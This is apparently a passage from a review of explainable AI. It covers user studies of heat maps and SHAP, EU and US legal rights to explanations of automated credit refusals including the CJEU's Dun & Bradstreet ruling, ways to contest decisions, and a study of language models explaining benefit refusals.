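Defenders of heat maps and feature scores can object that most of these experiments look little like real work, since hardly anyone has to guess a network's next label as a job. Müller accepts that results from such tasks may not carry over to decisions, but points out that developers and safety inspectors need to anticipate what a network will do. A more serious problem is that in 69% of the studies in Müller's review, participants saw everyday images that people can easily classify without help, so an explanation had little room to improve their answers.

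Most participants were also laypeople. At least 62% of the reviewed studies relied on them, and another 16% gave no information but probably did too. Only six of the 68 studies involved experts in the subject of the pictures, and four involved AI experts. Technical knowledge does not seem to solve the problem. The graduates in Kares and colleagues' experiment made large errors, and people who knew more about AI scored slightly lower in Collaris and colleagues' experiment. Knowledge of the subject could matter more. A radiologist knows where a sign of pneumonia should appear, so a bright patch in the wrong place may warn her but not a layperson.

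Only six studies in the review used medical images, too few for firm conclusions about doctors. The general pattern still gives hospitals reason to be careful, because reading a scan is a task about the picture, and in such tasks heat maps usually helped when the network was right. A hospital that wants heat maps as a safeguard should test them with its own doctors on cases that include wrong predictions. It should also give some of the doctors the predictions without the maps, to separate the effect of the maps from that of the predictions.

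Most participants had little time to learn how to use the charts. In the studies by Kares and colleagues and by Collaris and colleagues, sessions averaged less than half an hour, while a loan officer may see thousands of charts and later find out which borrowers repaid. Collaris and colleagues did see some improvement between the first chart and the second. With long experience, people could learn what the charts are good for, but they could also stop looking at them.

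Small samples make it hard to interpret the many studies that found no effect. If explanations have an effect size of 0.09, as Haag estimates, an experiment with two groups would need about 1,900 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Nearly all experiments are much smaller, so a result of "no effect" often means only that the effect was not large. An effect this small would also limit what a bank or hospital could gain, because explanations would rarely be the reason a particular decision turns out right.

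## Do these explanations give a person refused by an automated decision what the law requires?

A person refused by an automated system may have a legal right to an explanation, whether or not explanations improve decisions on average. Judges and legislators have therefore had to say what an adequate explanation contains.

### The case of CK

The main European ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her finances as too weak.

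CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain how it had reached its result. The company replied that the details were a trade secret. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her received "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The company added nothing, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done its duty, so CK went to court again. By then the company's information seemed to be wrong, because it suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

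The Vienna court asked an expert what CK needed to receive. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

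The CJEU chose a different standard. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The court interpreted this as an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data to produce the result. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the company cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse.

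Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court reasoned that the right is meant to help people contest such decisions, which the GDPR also allows, and that they cannot do this effectively without understanding the reasons.

The CJEU suggested in the judgment that a national court could accept as sufficient an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, but the CJEU did not say which differences a company has to cover.

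A company that claims a trade secret must still show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Austria's general rule against access in such cases is incompatible with the GDPR.

The words "actually applied" require what researchers call faithfulness, and "intelligible" requires that people can understand the explanation. The CJEU gave no test for either. Faithfulness is harder for an applicant to check, and CK had reason to doubt the company's account only because it contradicted the refusal.

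### Newer European rules

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies to most high-risk uses of AI, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the act as passed in 2024, the article takes effect on 2 August 2026.

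Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive requires a lender to give a clear and comprehensible explanation of how it assessed the applicant, including the logic and risks of any automated processing and its effects on the decision. EU countries must apply this rule from 20 November 2026.

For consumer loans, the directive may be the only law that matters. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The directive also covers more decisions than the GDPR because the assessment only has to involve automated processing, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee approve every refusal.

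The word "logic" remains vague. Górski notes that it could mean anything from a statement that the bank used AI to the complete formulas. Before the CK judgment, courts in Amsterdam and Austria had required companies to disclose only the weights they applied to everyone. An adviser to the CJEU had wanted companies to disclose the reasons for the individual result as well. The difference matters to an applicant whose case is unusual, because income may count most in general but hardly at all for her.

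Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to make Article 86 more precise by translating it into properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity. They rated ten explanation methods on each property. SHAP scored highest, with 0.80 out of 1, followed by Anchors with 0.68. The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, revising drafts by ChatGPT, and do not present the ratings as proof of compliance. They gave SHAP full marks for including only features that influence the output, but the version with conditional fill-in can include features that don't. They also did not test whether a SHAP chart helps anyone contest a decision.

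### Reasons for refusal in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled refused credit applicants in the United States to the specific reasons, either with the refusal or on request. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the act, says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help and that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A letter that lists "payment history" and "debt" may therefore be enough.

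For credit scores, the interpretation suggests choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with either the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed. This is the choice of baseline again, and it can change which reasons the letter gives. In the earlier example, the applicant scored 0.42, the average applicant scored 0.70 and the bank required 0.60. Suppose the model adds up a separate contribution for each feature, and applicants who only just pass score 0.62 on average. The last two columns show how far she is above or below the average for each group, using invented figures for those who only just passed.

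| Feature | Against all applicants | Against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Debt | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Payment history | −0.20 | −0.05 |

The main reason is her payment history by the first method and her debt by the second. The lender may use either.

In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, issued guidance saying that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons, even if their models are hard to explain. The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The act and Regulation B still require lenders to give reasons, but lenders no longer have the bureau's guidance on how that duty applies to complex models.

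Colorado's law on high-risk AI, as first passed in 2024, would have given people refused by an automated decision the right to know the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.

### What the refused applicant would learn

The bank could send the applicant her SHAP scores or a counterfactual. If the model adds up its features' contributions, an average payment history would raise her score by 0.20, to 0.62.

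| | SHAP list | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| What she learns | Payment history lowered her score by 0.20 and debt by 0.12, compared with the average applicant, and income raised it by 0.04 | With an average payment history, she would have got the loan |
| What she does not learn | The threshold, and which changes would have been enough | How her debt and income affected the score, and which other changes would have worked |

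The list is better at showing which of her data the bank used, as the CJEU requires. The counterfactual is closer to the court's suggestion of explaining how changes in her data would have affected the decision, so a bank that wanted to be safe could send both.

With only the list, she might decide to reduce her debt to the average. That would bring her to 0.54, and the bank would refuse her again. The theorem on recourse implies that if the model did not simply add up contributions, the list might not even show whether a change would help or hurt. Neither explanation shows whether the bank's records about her are correct. To check them, she needs the data, which the GDPR lets her request separately.

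### An error somewhere nearby

So far the applicant has wanted recourse, meaning a different result next time. To contest the refusal, she needs evidence that the bank misjudged her. The two aims usually require different information. Huang and Grote point out that recourse depends on features she can change, whereas a complaint about discrimination depends on features such as race or age, which she mostly can't change and the bank should not use.

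Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a bank's refusal of a loan can be wrong. The applicant would have repaid the loan, or her true chance of repaying, given what the bank knows about her, was above the bank's threshold but the model put it below. They argue that the bank's own principles commit it to reversing either mistake if she can show that it occurred in her case.

Common explanations can't show whether a refusal was a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit records. It refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. LIME also gave loan size a positive weight. Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get, so the model has probably made a mistake. But the mistake may be in accepting the larger loan rather than in refusing the smaller one.

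A simplified version of their proof uses one feature, *x*, and a threshold of 0.5. A person's true chance of repaying is *x*, but the model estimates it as 2*x* when *x* is 0.5 or less.

| *x* | True chance | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Grant | Refuse |

The first person can point out that the model accepts somebody very similar to her. She is right that the two deserve the same decision, but both should be refused.

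Freiesleben and colleagues proved similar results for LIME and for anchors. LIME is weaker evidence than a counterfactual, because a weight with the wrong sign shows only that some nearby probability is inaccurate, which may not affect any decision. They expect Shapley values to do no better, since these depend heavily on the model's outputs for people very unlike the applicant. If her intuition is wrong, for example because very high incomes really do go with irregular earnings, a conflict with any of these explanations reveals nothing about the model's accuracy.

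The German example is extreme. The tree had no limit on its depth and was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. A better model should produce fewer such oddities, but the proofs do not depend on the model's accuracy.

### Three kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision.

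The first is disagreement between equally good models, called predictive multiplicity. A bank could usually have trained many models that fit its data equally well, for example by starting from different random numbers. Suppose 30 of 100 such models would grant the applicant's loan and 70 would refuse it. A model picked at random then has at least a 30% chance of deciding her case wrongly, whichever decision is correct. The 30% figure does not apply directly to the refusal she received, because if refusing her is correct, all 70 models that refuse her are right. But she can argue that her result depended on an arbitrary choice of model.

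The second is wrong data. If the late payments in her file belong to someone with the same name, the bank can correct the file and run the model again. Her score might rise to 0.62, and the bank could hardly object to that result without questioning its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues propose helping people find such errors by letting them see their data and test the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

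The third is overruling evidence, relevant information the model never considered. For example, the applicant might have just signed a contract for a much better job. The model has no feature for this, so she has to persuade an employee that it makes repayment likely enough. Freiesleben and colleagues say this is often the closest an applicant can get to showing that she would have repaid, though they admit it is difficult to put into practice.

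In their view, the GDPR arguably gives people access to all three already. It lets people express their point of view, which could include new evidence, and it calls for measures to correct inaccurate data and reduce errors. They also say that standard explanations alone do not satisfy the right to contest a decision. The CJEU was more favourable to such explanations. It suggested that telling people how different data would have changed the result could be enough, but it was defining "meaningful information", not the evidence needed to win a challenge. The case for access to one's own data is strong, since the court confirmed that right. The case for a right to learn what rival models would have decided is weaker, because the judgment does not mention one.

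### A defence of counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who popularized counterfactual explanations in 2017, thought these explanations could help people contest decisions as well as change future ones. The explanations are easy to produce, most people can understand them, and the company does not have to reveal how its model works.

Huang and Grote defend a more limited version of this view. They argue that information makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious possibility of error and so warrants a review. Freiesleben and colleagues require enough information to overturn the decision. By Huang and Grote's lower standard, the strange result about the German loan could well justify a review, even though it does not show that the refusal was wrong.

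Counterfactuals are strongest as evidence of discrimination, a topic Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. If a job applicant learns that the model would have invited him to an interview if he were white and everything else were the same, he may need no further evidence to demand a new decision. It doesn't matter whether the model also makes mistakes about other people.

Getting the right counterfactual is difficult because many are true of any one decision, and a company can choose a harmless one. A rejected applicant may learn that a PhD would have got her the job, but not that being a man would have too. Testing one feature at a time may also miss discrimination. A model might accept a white man but reject a black woman with the same record, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with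 the number of forbidden features.

Huang and Grote therefore want applicants to choose several counterfactuals themselves, with help from case workers who know the law and the model. The number of queries would have to be limited, because a user who made enough of them could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. This process would cost far more than putting one automatic sentence in a refusal letter. For simple errors in the data, they agree that showing people their records works better than giving them counterfactuals. If a bank has miscalculated a woman's debt-to-income ratio, for example, a counterfactual will alert her to the mistake only if it mentions that ratio.

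### Explanation or justification?

Górski thinks the law should require a justification rather than a technical explanation. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them, not a record of which neurons fired. In Polish law, a court that relies on an expert can't just say that the expert decided. Górski argues that a bank should likewise justify a refusal in its own words, even if it relied on a credit agency's score, and that weights and formulas give consumers little they can act on.

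Many refusal letters would improve if the bank had to state why the information it relied on is relevant to the loan. An applicant refused a small loan over a missed payment from six years ago could then dispute the rule as well as the number. The directive supports such a dispute because it allows only information that is relevant, necessary and proportionate to the loan.

But a justification can be convincing without describing how the bank reached its decision, as when the university in Lipton's example said it chose students for leadership. The CJEU's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" rules out such a justification. The bank must therefore cite facts that affected the model's output, so it still needs some technical analysis to write an honest justification.

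### Correct reasons and useless advice

Górski suggests that language models could draft such justifications, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, shows that an explanation can fail even when its facts are right. In one test case, a family applying for public housing in the United States had assets over the $100,000 limit and owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. A language model correctly explained that their assets were too high. But if the family had reduced their assets and applied again, the housing authority would still have refused them because of the home.

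Arunkumar tested 20 language models on 420 refusals under seven sets of written rules, three for American public benefits and four for access to computer systems. An explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited would have reversed the decision while the person's request stayed the same. These are the results for the kind of refusal that usually had several separate reasons.

| Language models | Explanations that passed, lowest to highest model |
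|---|---|
| Small open models (8 to 21 billion parameters) | 23% to 70% |
| Larger open models (27 to 32 billion) | 44% to 97% |
| Leading commercial models | 92% to 99% |

Even the commercial models averaged only 84% when there were four or more reasons. Checking whether the cited reason was true separated useful explanations from useless ones no better than chance. Arunkumar got much better results by asking a strong language model whether acting on the explanation would work.

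All 14 open models that had passed less than 90% of the time did better when told to name every rule behind the refusal. Asking what the person should change did not help the three small models tested this way, and following their advice exactly as written would have reversed only 17% to 21% of the refusals. No advice could have worked for some people, because in the three benefit systems 45% to 86% of the possible refusals with several reasons depended on facts that the applicant could not reasonably change.

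The percentages do not apply to bank loans, because Arunkumar used invented cases and strict rules, whereas in a credit score a good income can make up for a large debt. But a letter that names only the applicant's debt could mislead her in the same way, because reducing the debt to the average would leave her at 0.54. The bank can check this before sending the letter by changing the debt in her file and rerunning the model.
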